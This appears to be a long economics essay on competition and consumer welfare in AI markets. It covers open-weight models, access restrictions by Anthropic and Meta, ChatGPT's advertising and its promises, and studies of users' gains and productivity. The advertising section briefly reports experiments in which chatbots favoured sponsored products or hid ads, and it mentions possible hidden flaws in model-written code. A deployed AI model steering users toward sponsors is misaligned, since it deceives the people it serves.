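A ban on Chinese models could weaken competition in the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and only about four months behind the American frontier. The effect would depend on what the ban covered. In early 2025, several American states barred the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government devices, partly because it sent data to China. Those bans had little effect on competition. A ban on the weights themselves would also stop American companies from running Chinese models on their own computers, which they can do without sending data abroad. The models may pose other risks, such as hidden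 flaws in the code they write, but a ban that protected American customers from those risks would also leave them with weaker competition.

Open-weight developers could also stop releasing new models, because training is expensive and hosts that didn't pay for it can undercut them. The downloaded models would still work, but they would soon be poor substitutes for newer ones. Leading models on OpenRouter lost 96% of their revenue share in a year, so last year's open models would do little to limit prices for anyone who needed the best.

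The limit could also weaken even if the gap between models stayed the same, because each failure costs more as people give AI more important work. In the example, if fixing a failed program cost $1,000 instead of $100, the closed company could charge up to $101.

### Closing off outside access

Some AI companies have restricted access they used to give more freely, which resembles enclosure more than a price rise does.

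In January 2026 Anthropic blocked independent coding tools such as OpenCode from using customers' Claude subscriptions. The tools had been signing in as if they were Anthropic's own program, Claude Code. Anthropic said this broke its terms and caused faults that it couldn't easily diagnose. In April it also stopped subscriptions from covering use through OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, saying it hadn't designed subscriptions for such heavy use. Customers could still connect these tools to Claude by paying per token.

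The explanation about heavy use is believable, since the heaviest subscribers probably cost Anthropic more than they pay. But the rule also steers people towards Anthropic's own tool. A programmer on a $200 plan who uses $500 worth of tokens a month would pay $200 to use them in Claude Code but $500 in an independent tool, where it is easier to switch to a rival's model. Competition softened the effect when OpenAI responded in January by letting people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode.

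An app maker can also lose access to a model because of who owns it or may buy it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access. *The Inference Bottleneck* is about this kind of conflict, in which a company supplies businesses it also competes with and can hurt them without raising prices. It finds that the supplier has less reason to do so when those businesses can easily change models.

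Meta restricted rivals' access to customers rather than to models. In October 2025 it announced that WhatsApp would bar general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, from its business interface from 15 January 2026. Meta said it had built the interface for companies to serve their customers, and that chatbots were straining it. Meta's own assistant remained on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy in December 2025, and in March 2026 Meta offered to let rivals back in across Europe for a year, for a fee. Of these cases, this one most resembles the earlier platforms, because WhatsApp does have a strong network effect. Users can't take their group chats to an app with a better choice of assistants.

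### Who may learn from a model's answers?

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. They argue that a rival could otherwise copy at little cost what they spent billions developing. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry.

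Many writers and artists find these terms galling, because the companies trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Boyle's objection to the second enclosure applies here, except that the companies drew on the common store of human writing and now restrict what others can do with the output. Still, most users will never train a model, and a company that couldn't stop copying would have less reason to pay for research. The terms affect users mainly by slowing the cheap competitors that would otherwise hold prices down.

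Meta, by contrast, loosened its restrictions for a while. Its licence used to ban developers from using its Llama models' outputs to improve other companies' models, but Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

### Meta's change of mind

Mark Zuckerberg argued for open-weight models when Meta released Llama 3.1. He wrote that developers don't want to depend on a supplier that can change its model or its terms. He said that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he didn't want the same to happen with AI. He added that giving Llama away cost Meta little, because selling access to models wasn't its business.

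A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI division, without publishing its weights. The company said it hoped to open later versions.

The safety reason may be sincere, since nobody can recall downloaded weights if they turn out to be dangerous. But Meta had also fallen behind its rivals and spent heavily to catch up, so it had more to lose by giving a good model away. In the 2024 letter, Meta had been fairly frank that openness suited its business, and it did not promise to keep releasing weights. Developers who took the letter as a promise relied on Meta's interests staying the same. They can keep using the old Llama models but can't make Meta release a new one.

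OpenAI had meanwhile become slightly more open, releasing open-weight models in the summer of 2025 while keeping its best ones closed. A company's openness seems to depend a good deal on whether it is ahead of its competitors. A company that is behind gains customers and goodwill by giving models away, which a leader has less reason to do because it can sell its models.

### Can AI do the work of moving?

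AI may make it harder for AI companies to lock customers in, because much of the difficulty of switching is tedious work that agents do well. An agent can rewrite a firm's code for a new supplier, adjust hundreds of saved instructions and run the old and new models side by side to see where they differ. Earlier platforms were different, because no tool could have moved a seller's customers from Amazon to another site.

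Checking the work is harder to automate. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI lowers the cost of doing a job much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification takes human time. Suppose moving an insurer's claims system once took four weeks of rewriting and two of checking. If an agent cuts the rewriting to a day, the move still takes just over two weeks, down from six, and the insurer would still hesitate to move for a 5% discount. It could have another AI do the checking, but the two models might miss the same errors.

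An agent also can't transfer data it has no access to. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations, and in March 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to import another chatbot's memory into Claude. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored, and then gives the list to Claude. This works only if the old chatbot answers fully, and its maker has an incentive to make leaving harder. The list also omits anything the old company has inferred about the user but not stored as readable text.

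Firms have more to lose. An agent that has handled a company's invoices for three years may have built up a record of which customers pay late, which exceptions the finance director allows and which of its mistakes people corrected. Any new agent can read that record if the firm keeps it in its own files. But if the AI company keeps the record and won't release it, a new agent, however good, would have to learn it all again. Rules on data portability would then matter more to the firm than the price of tokens.

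## What has advertising done to ChatGPT's promises?

OpenAI's promises about advertising can be tested, unlike most promises AI companies make, which are too vague or too distant. The company published them as five principles in January 2026, about three weeks before ChatGPT showed its first advertisement, and has since built an advertising business that gives it reasons to compromise on them.

### From last resort to $3 billion a year

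In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for AI companies and worried about its effect on users' trust. By early 2026 he was hopeful about it because many people wanted to use a lot of AI without paying, according to Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found*. OpenAI announced its advertising principles on 16 January and began showing ads on 9 February to American adults on its free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

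The ads reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, then Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. By October they were running in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

Revenue has grown just as quickly. OpenAI announced at the end of August that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday online sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The rate may well fall back in January.

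Even $3 billion a year is less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI expects to take in this year. In April the company expected to make $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, The Daily Upside reported. A generous estimate is about $1.6 billion, assuming a pace of $1 billion a year from launch to the end of August and $3 billion a year after that. OpenAI will probably fall well short of its target, which gives it a reason to show people more ads.

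### How an ad gets into a chat

While ChatGPT answers a question, a separate system looks for an ad to accompany the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a language model reads the chat and suggests candidates, and that the system finds others by turning the chat into search queries. The candidates then compete in an auction that, like Google's, considers both relevance and the bid. The winner usually appears below the answer. Since October, ads have also appeared while ChatGPT generates an image.

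OpenAI also draws on past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user, depending on the country and the user's settings. Even a temporary chat, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's account, can trigger an ad, according to the Standard-Examiner.

Advertisers use "context hints" to describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear, and OpenAI gives them totals of views and clicks. Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers can't see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and that OpenAI doesn't plan to report on individual prompts. Google's advertisers lost control when Google hid more of the searches that triggered their ads. In ChatGPT, the same secrecy also protects users, who often tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search engine.

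Advertisers have gained other tools since the launch. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) reports that they can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and aim ads at the ChatGPT users on them. A list must match at least 25,000 users, which prevents an advertiser from singling out one person. OpenAI says it deletes the files after processing, usually within a day. Many advertisers also install OpenAI's tracking code on their own websites to measure what people do after seeing an ad.

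OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18, users it predicts are under 18, or subscribers to its more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI has described that option only for the free plan, so Go subscribers, who already pay, would have to pay more to avoid ads.

### Which promises has OpenAI kept?

The first five rows come from the principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The last row gives a rule for the initial test.

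| Promise | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads don't influence answers | Outsiders can't check |
| Ads are separate from answers and clearly labelled | Kept, as far as outsiders can see |
| Chats stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them users' data | No known breach, but targeting has become more precise |
| Users can always avoid ads, and at least one paid plan has none | Kept |
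| OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT | Outsiders can't check |
| No ads near sensitive or regulated topics | Changed |

**Answers.** The most thorough outside study is an audit by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They set up 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, but an answer could still favour an advertiser without any visible sign. A researcher might learn more by buying ads for an obscure product and checking whether ChatGPT began to recommend it, though that test would miss any favouritism towards big advertisers.

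**Privacy.** OpenAI's promise to keep chats "private from advertisers" is narrower than a promise to keep them private. 404 Media had already revealed that OpenAI's contractors read some users' chats. Advertisers can also make good guesses about chats they never see. Suppose a lender uses the hint "people worried about debt" and links its ad to a web page reachable only through that ad. Anyone who visits the page has probably discussed debt with ChatGPT, and if they fill in a form, the lender learns their name too.

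OpenAI promised to offer an ad-free paid plan but didn't say what it would cost. It also left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. It could put ads on Plus and double the price of Pro without breaking its promise. OpenAI has already added ads to Go, another paid plan. It had launched Go in 171 countries by January, before ChatGPT carried any ads, so people in Mexico or Brazil could pay for it for months before the ads arrived.

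**Time spent.** *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026), which covered more than 400,000 answers, found that ChatGPT showed an ad with about 13% of its answers in June. At that rate, somebody who asks eight more questions sees about one more ad, so OpenAI has a reason to keep people talking. That reason is weaker than Facebook's was, because most ad campaigns now aim for clicks or sales instead of views, and OpenAI has to pay for the computing behind each answer, so a long, idle chat could lose money. Still, only OpenAI knows what it trains and tests ChatGPT to do.

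**Sensitive topics.** In January, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". By June, the rules on its help pages barred ads near *personal* health conversations and allowed some health and finance companies to advertise. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the rules changed four times between March and August. The revised rule is defensible, since someone comparing vitamins is in a different position from someone who has just found a lump. But people often ask about their own illnesses in general terms, so the software has to infer which questions are personal. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, expresses doubt that it can.

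OpenAI didn't strictly break its word on sensitive topics, because it had said that the rule applied to the test and that it would expand as its safeguards matured. It has visibly loosened only rules that it had described as provisional.

### Would users notice a sponsored answer?

If ChatGPT's answers started to favour advertisers, users would probably be slow to notice. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. The participants had trouble spotting the ads and preferred answers with hidden ones.

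It would also be easy to make a chatbot favour sponsored products. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions mildly encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examined that experiment and found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models by asking for a table of the options, which took about thirty tokens. Neither experiment is evidence that OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to favour sponsors.

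In another experiment, by Qin and colleagues, labelling an ad for a product people were looking for made them trust the AI less, because it seemed less neutral. A company that hid its ads might therefore earn more and look more trustworthy, at least until somebody found out. Because labelling ads carries this risk, OpenAI's labels are better evidence of its honesty than its statements about trust.

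OpenAI may not keep ads so clearly separate. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that resemble the material around them. OpenAI may only mean something like buying a product inside ChatGPT, but its promise to keep ads separate will probably be hardest to honor here.

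### Wider access or weaker safeguards?

OpenAI argues that advertising funds access for people who can't or won't pay for it themselves. When Anthropic mocked chatbot ads during the Super Bowl, Altman called the company "dishonest" and said its expensive product mainly served "rich people". According to AIChief, he also said that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States. Most consumers seem willing to accept ads in exchange for free access, judging by the panel in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

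Ads don't yet cover the cost of the free plan. They bring in $3 billion a year, or about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, which is half of the roughly $5 that each free user cost OpenAI in 2025. This supports OpenAI's argument, because a free plan that loses less money is more likely to survive. But OpenAI would probably have to show far more ads, or charge far more for them, to cover the full cost.

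Poorer users may see more of those ads. In the audit by Lurie and colleagues, the odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income assigned to a simulated account, so a $50,000 difference would cut the odds by nearly two thirds. The researchers couldn't say why, and accounts with different incomes may have asked about different things.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained her reasons in the New York Times. She argued that as OpenAI's advertising business grew, it would give the company ever stronger incentives to override its own rules, as had happened at Facebook. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, and she didn't object to all advertising.

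The first ten months fit her prediction. The principles have held, as far as anyone can tell, while the rules around them have loosened. But a careful company with a new product would also start with strict rules and relax them as it learned. To know which explanation is right, we would need to see OpenAI either turn down a lot of advertising money to keep a principle or drop one for the money.

Advertisers provide less than a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, so they aren't yet its main source of money. Some critics nevertheless think the incentives have already changed. *Advertising Will Change AI*, published by the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers are now the customers "with the real money".

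### When ads help people on cheap plans

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out who gains and who loses when an AI company adds advertising to its subscriptions. The company in the model has no competitors, and it chooses each plan's answer quality, amount of advertising and price. Ads make a plan less useful, but better answers make its ads more valuable. The company can't tell how much any one customer values quality, so it has to design plans that lead customers to sort themselves through the plan they choose.

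Without advertising, this company offers some people nothing useful, even if they would pay more than it costs to serve them. A good cheap plan would tempt its richer customers to switch down, and it would have to cut its other prices to keep them. Let *θ* be what a person would pay for one unit of quality, *F*(*θ*) the share of people who would pay less than that, and *f*(*θ*) the density of people at that value. What the company gains by serving the person, after those price cuts, is their "virtual value":

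*θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*)) / *f*(*θ*)

Suppose people's values are spread evenly between $0 and $1. The formula then becomes 2*θ* − 1. For somebody who would pay 40 cents, it gives minus 20 cents, because the company collects 40 cents but gives up 60 cents in price cuts to everyone who would pay more. So the company leaves that person out. Advertising can reverse that decision, which is OpenAI's argument about access. The company gains by serving the person if advertising on the same unit earns more than 20 cents plus the cost of computing.

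But ads can raise the price for people who never see one. Here is a simplified example with a cheap plan and an ad-free plan that is worth $50 a month to a heavy user:

| | Cheap plan has no ads | Cheap plan has ads |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the cheap plan to a light user | $10 | $8 |
| Price of the cheap plan | $10 | $8 |
| Value of the cheap plan to a heavy user | $30 | $24 |
| Heavy user's gain from choosing the cheap plan | $20 | $16 |
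| Most the company can charge for the ad-free plan | $30 | $34 |

The heavy user pays $4 more for the same service because the ads have made the alternative worse. If Go is the cheap plan and Plus the ad-free one, putting ads on Go makes it easier for OpenAI to raise the price of Plus.

Compared with a company that sells only subscriptions, one that offers plans with some ads alongside ad-free ones in the full model benefits some people on the plans with the most ads and leaves everyone on the other plans worse off. Banning ads would remove the money that pays for the cheapest service, and Ji and colleagues find cases in which a moderate limit on advertising leaves users better off overall than either a ban or no limit. They also find that cheaper computing can lead the company to improve its answers and show fewer ads, yet earn more from advertising in total, because each remaining ad is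 worth more.

How much the poorest users gain from ads depends on what they would have had without them. In the model, they would have had no useful plan, but ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before it carried ads. Ads have therefore widened access only to the extent that OpenAI would otherwise have cut back that plan. Given its large losses, OpenAI might plausibly have done so, but nobody outside the company can be sure.

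The price rise for heavy users depends on there being no competitors. A real subscriber who doesn't want to pay $34 can cancel and try Claude or Gemini.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. The promise rules out sponsored links beside a chat, advertisers' influence on answers and product placements that the user didn't ask for, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have changed its position since. Keeping the promise costs Anthropic much less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges and it has far fewer users to support. The promise is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's character, but a fairly good guide to what the company will do while its business stays the same.

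Google has promised less than OpenAI. Two days before OpenAI's announcement in January, Google said only that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said OpenAI had perhaps turned to ads "so early" because it needed the revenue. Search Engine Land reported that Gemini still had no ads in late March, but that Google wasn't ruling them out. Google doesn't seem to have announced a change since then.

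Google can wait to put ads in Gemini because it already sells them beside AI answers elsewhere. They appear with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers a count of these ads during this year's holiday shopping season. Somebody who asks Google which headphones to buy may see ads even if Gemini has none.

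As long as Google offers a free version of Gemini without ads, OpenAI risks losing users each time it adds more ads to ChatGPT. That risk may protect ChatGPT's users better than OpenAI's principles do, but the protection would largely disappear if Google put ads in Gemini too.

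## How much do users gain from AI today, and who measured it?

Most people pay nothing for AI, so researchers can learn little from its price about what users gain. Instead, they can ask people how much money they would accept to give it up, or give it to some people at random and compare their work or learning with everybody else's. They can also study records of what people did before and after they started using it. But people may misjudge what AI does for them, a trial covers only the tasks chosen for it, and records of behavior don't show whether people were better off.

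### Large gains, small revenue

Users' total gain can be many times what a company earns. Suppose five people value a chatbot at $100, $40, $15, $8 and $2 a month. The first needs more than the free plan allows and pays $20 a month, while the others use the free plan. The company takes in $20, and the consumer surplus is $145, of which the subscriber gets $80 and the others get $65.

In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated users' gains from AI in the United States at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. They asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for varying sums of money. According to slides by Collis, 56% of users turned down $1 and 12% turned down $400. The average user wanted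 $98 a month, which for 82.3 million users comes to $97 billion a year.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the exercise with larger samples:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment wanted per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

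In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen updates the estimate of the surplus to $183 billion in July 2026. AI had more users than in March, but the average user valued it slightly less.

The median user would go without AI for a month for about $11, far below the $124.50 average and roughly a third of what the typical Facebook user wanted in the advertising experiment. But 12% of AI users turned down the highest offer, $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the average, and so nearly half of the $172 billion total. Some of them may value AI at far more than $500, which would make the total too low. However, the AI offers were hypothetical, whereas some of Facebook's were real, and hypothetical money is easier to turn down.

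Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users capture most of the value of AI, because the companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was only about $14 billion in 2025. That figure excludes what businesses pay, although almost half of the people surveyed used AI for work. Anthropic and OpenAI together should take in roughly $85 billion worldwide this year, if Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third. American users' surplus is still larger than that, but by less than the twelvefold margin over consumer revenue.

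### What people do with the time, and what students learn

Trials measure what AI does for people without relying on their opinion of it. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks in a well-known early trial, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, and the weaker writers gained most. The models have improved a lot since then.

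People also seem to save time at home. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* describes a study of households' web browsing. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers relied on each household's use of websites that ChatGPT could replace, measured in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They estimate that using ChatGPT raised leisure's share of a household's online time by 31 percentage points and cut the share spent on productive tasks by 21 points. The most likely explanation is that people finish their online chores sooner, but they might also be accepting ChatGPT's first answer without checking it elsewhere, which would look the same in the records.

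The results for learning are worse. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and others with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students given unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 17% lower in maths after losing it than students who had never had it. A version that helped students work through problems instead of giving solutions did little or no such harm.

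Rojas et al. (2025) compared sections of a university course with and without structured access to AI. Students in the AI section rated the course more highly and were more eager to keep using AI. Their exam scores were no higher, though, so relying only on students' opinions would have made the experiment look like a clear success.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

Experienced professionals can misjudge their own gain too. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, paid 16 programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time,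 and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

This is awkward for surveys about giving up AI. Someone who thinks AI saves them eight hours a week will want a lot of money to go without it, even if it actually costs them time. (They may also find the work less tiring, which is a real gain that a stopwatch misses.)

The 19% figure, which critics of AI still quote, was measured with tools that are now well out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

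METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One programmer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, is consistent with this. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected it to help substantially.

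The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One developer in it also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had only one task and can't show how either group would have done without AI. But if a newer model can nearly double people's speed compared with an older one, a trial from early 2025 is a poor guide to what programmers gain now.

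### Do the results depend on who paid?

The companies' own results are often impressive. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, tested Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub sells. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Here are those results beside others on roughly the same question:

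| Who measured it | What they measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, GitHub and MIT | Time to write a simple web server | 56% less |
| METR, early 2025 | Time on real tasks in large projects | 19% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | Time on real tasks in varied projects | 4–18% less |
| Anthropic | Code merged per day by its own staff | 8 times as much |
| A technology trade association | Workers' own estimates of their productivity | 15% more |
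| METR's survey | Technical workers' own estimates of the value of their work | 40–100% more |

The companies' figures are the most flattering in the table, but they come from the easiest tests. Becker and colleagues point out that writing a basic web server is unlike most programming and that models have probably been trained on many examples of it. Independent researchers, including Noy and Zhang, have also found large gains on short, well-defined tasks.

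The survey results don't follow a simple pattern by funder either. The 15% figure comes from *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025), published by an association that lobbies for technology companies. The much higher figures come from METR (2026), which has no product to sell. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who presumably gain more from AI than the average worker.

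The choice of question seems to matter more than the funder. When METR asked its respondents how much faster they worked with AI, the median answer was three times as fast, well above the gain they reported in the value of their work. METR suspects that people use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it. METR also thinks Anthropic's surveys of its own staff may exaggerate the gains because the questions are about speed.

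Counting code has a similar weakness. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' output of software didn't rise to match, because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. The funders included the payments company Stripe, but no seller of coding tools. The gains may still be reaching the wider economy. By March 2026, the economist Alex Imas thought they were starting to appear in national statistics (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

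Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that Anthropic's eightfold increase implies researchers there were getting more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. That's a reasonable thing to protect, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

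A company can make its product look good without falsifying anything, by choosing a task that suits the product or publishing the measure that has risen most.

### Products that people use but wish didn't exist

Even when people accurately report how much they would accept to give up a product, their answer can be a misleading measure of how much they gain from it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

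The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. A standard study would have ended there, with these sums counted as consumer surplus.

Then the researchers asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university at once, which they said they would do if they could recruit two thirds of the students there. Instead of needing payment, the average TikTok user would have paid $24 for everyone to leave, themselves included, and the average Instagram user would have paid $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

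The two answers are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. The average user would pay $24 to live in a world without TikTok, but would be $55 worse off if they left while everyone else stayed. So they stay, and a survey records a benefit of $55. Among users who wanted the app gone, fear of missing out was the most common reason they gave for still using it.

When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, users wanted a large payment to accept everyone losing them. This suggests that the students weren't simply expressing a dislike of technology companies or a wish for their friends to look at their phones less. A more serious limitation is that only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media.

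### Could AI be a trap as well?

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child. Parents had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine whether they received the subscription or cash. They offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did.

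The researchers also told some parents about the Turkish trial. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, but they were willing to pay about as much as before. Of these parents, 57% would have preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of those who had heard only about its benefits.

This evidence is slightly weaker than the TikTok result. Nobody had to pay to say they wanted a ban, and the parents weren't the ones using the AI. The researchers also excluded about half of the people who tried to take part because they failed a question about how the payments worked. Still, the parents' willingness to pay clearly includes some fear of their children falling behind, so a survey that counted all of it as benefit would overstate the gain.

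Nobody seems to have run the same experiment at work. I expect the answer to depend on how competitive the work is. AI can fix bugs even if every programmer uses it, but if every applicant for a job uses it to polish a cover letter, they all have to use it and none of them is more likely to be hired. Most jobs involve both kinds of work. In METR's survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month, which could reflect how useful the tools are or how worried people are about competing with colleagues who have them.

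### Why today's gain doesn't guarantee tomorrow's

AI companies can fairly say that their products benefit users now. I think most adults who choose to use them do benefit, although the typical user's gain is probably far below the average, and students with unrestricted access may be worse off.

But that doesn't show that users will keep benefiting. Suppose the company ends the free plan for the five people with the chatbot and charges everyone $20. Two of them pay, so its revenue doubles to $40. The users' total gain falls from $145 to $100, even though the chatbot is as useful as before. A large surplus means that users are doing well, but also that a company has a lot it could take from them.

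Competition limits how much of users' gains an AI company can take. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up *all* AI tools. A user who would want $100 for that might switch from ChatGPT to Gemini for almost nothing. The researchers found no significant difference between the amounts ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users wanted, as we would expect if the tools are close substitutes. If they are, users' future gains depend more on whether those substitutes survive than on how useful AI is.

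The measured gain can also grow because users have lost skills. A student who has forgotten how to solve equations unaided will want more money to give up AI than one who can still solve them, so a survey will show a larger benefit. Something similar may be happening to adults. One programmer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after becoming "more used to taking an Uber".

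## What could hold an AI company to its promises?

People who are used to working with AI will be affected by what its supplier does next year, but mostly they have only the supplier's promises to rely on. A promise deserves more weight when the company that made it would lose by breaking it or is unable to break it. Economists call such a promise a *credible commitment*.

Suppose a chatbot company promises to delete its users' chats after a month. Keeping the chats would earn it $50 million, but it would lose $400 million in business if the public found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, breaking the promise costs $40 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would break it. At 20%, the average cost is $80 million, and the company would keep the promise. An outside auditor could therefore make the promise more credible by raising the chance of discovery, even if the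 penalty stayed the same. Once the company has permanently deleted a chat, it can no longer break its promise about that chat.

It also matters who can impose the penalty. One trouble with a promise to benefit humanity is that humanity can't sue.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary American company take a legal risk if they openly put a mission ahead of their shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders adopted to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from making the site more commercial. Directors of a public benefit corporation face much less of that risk. They must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, as Anthropic tells investors.

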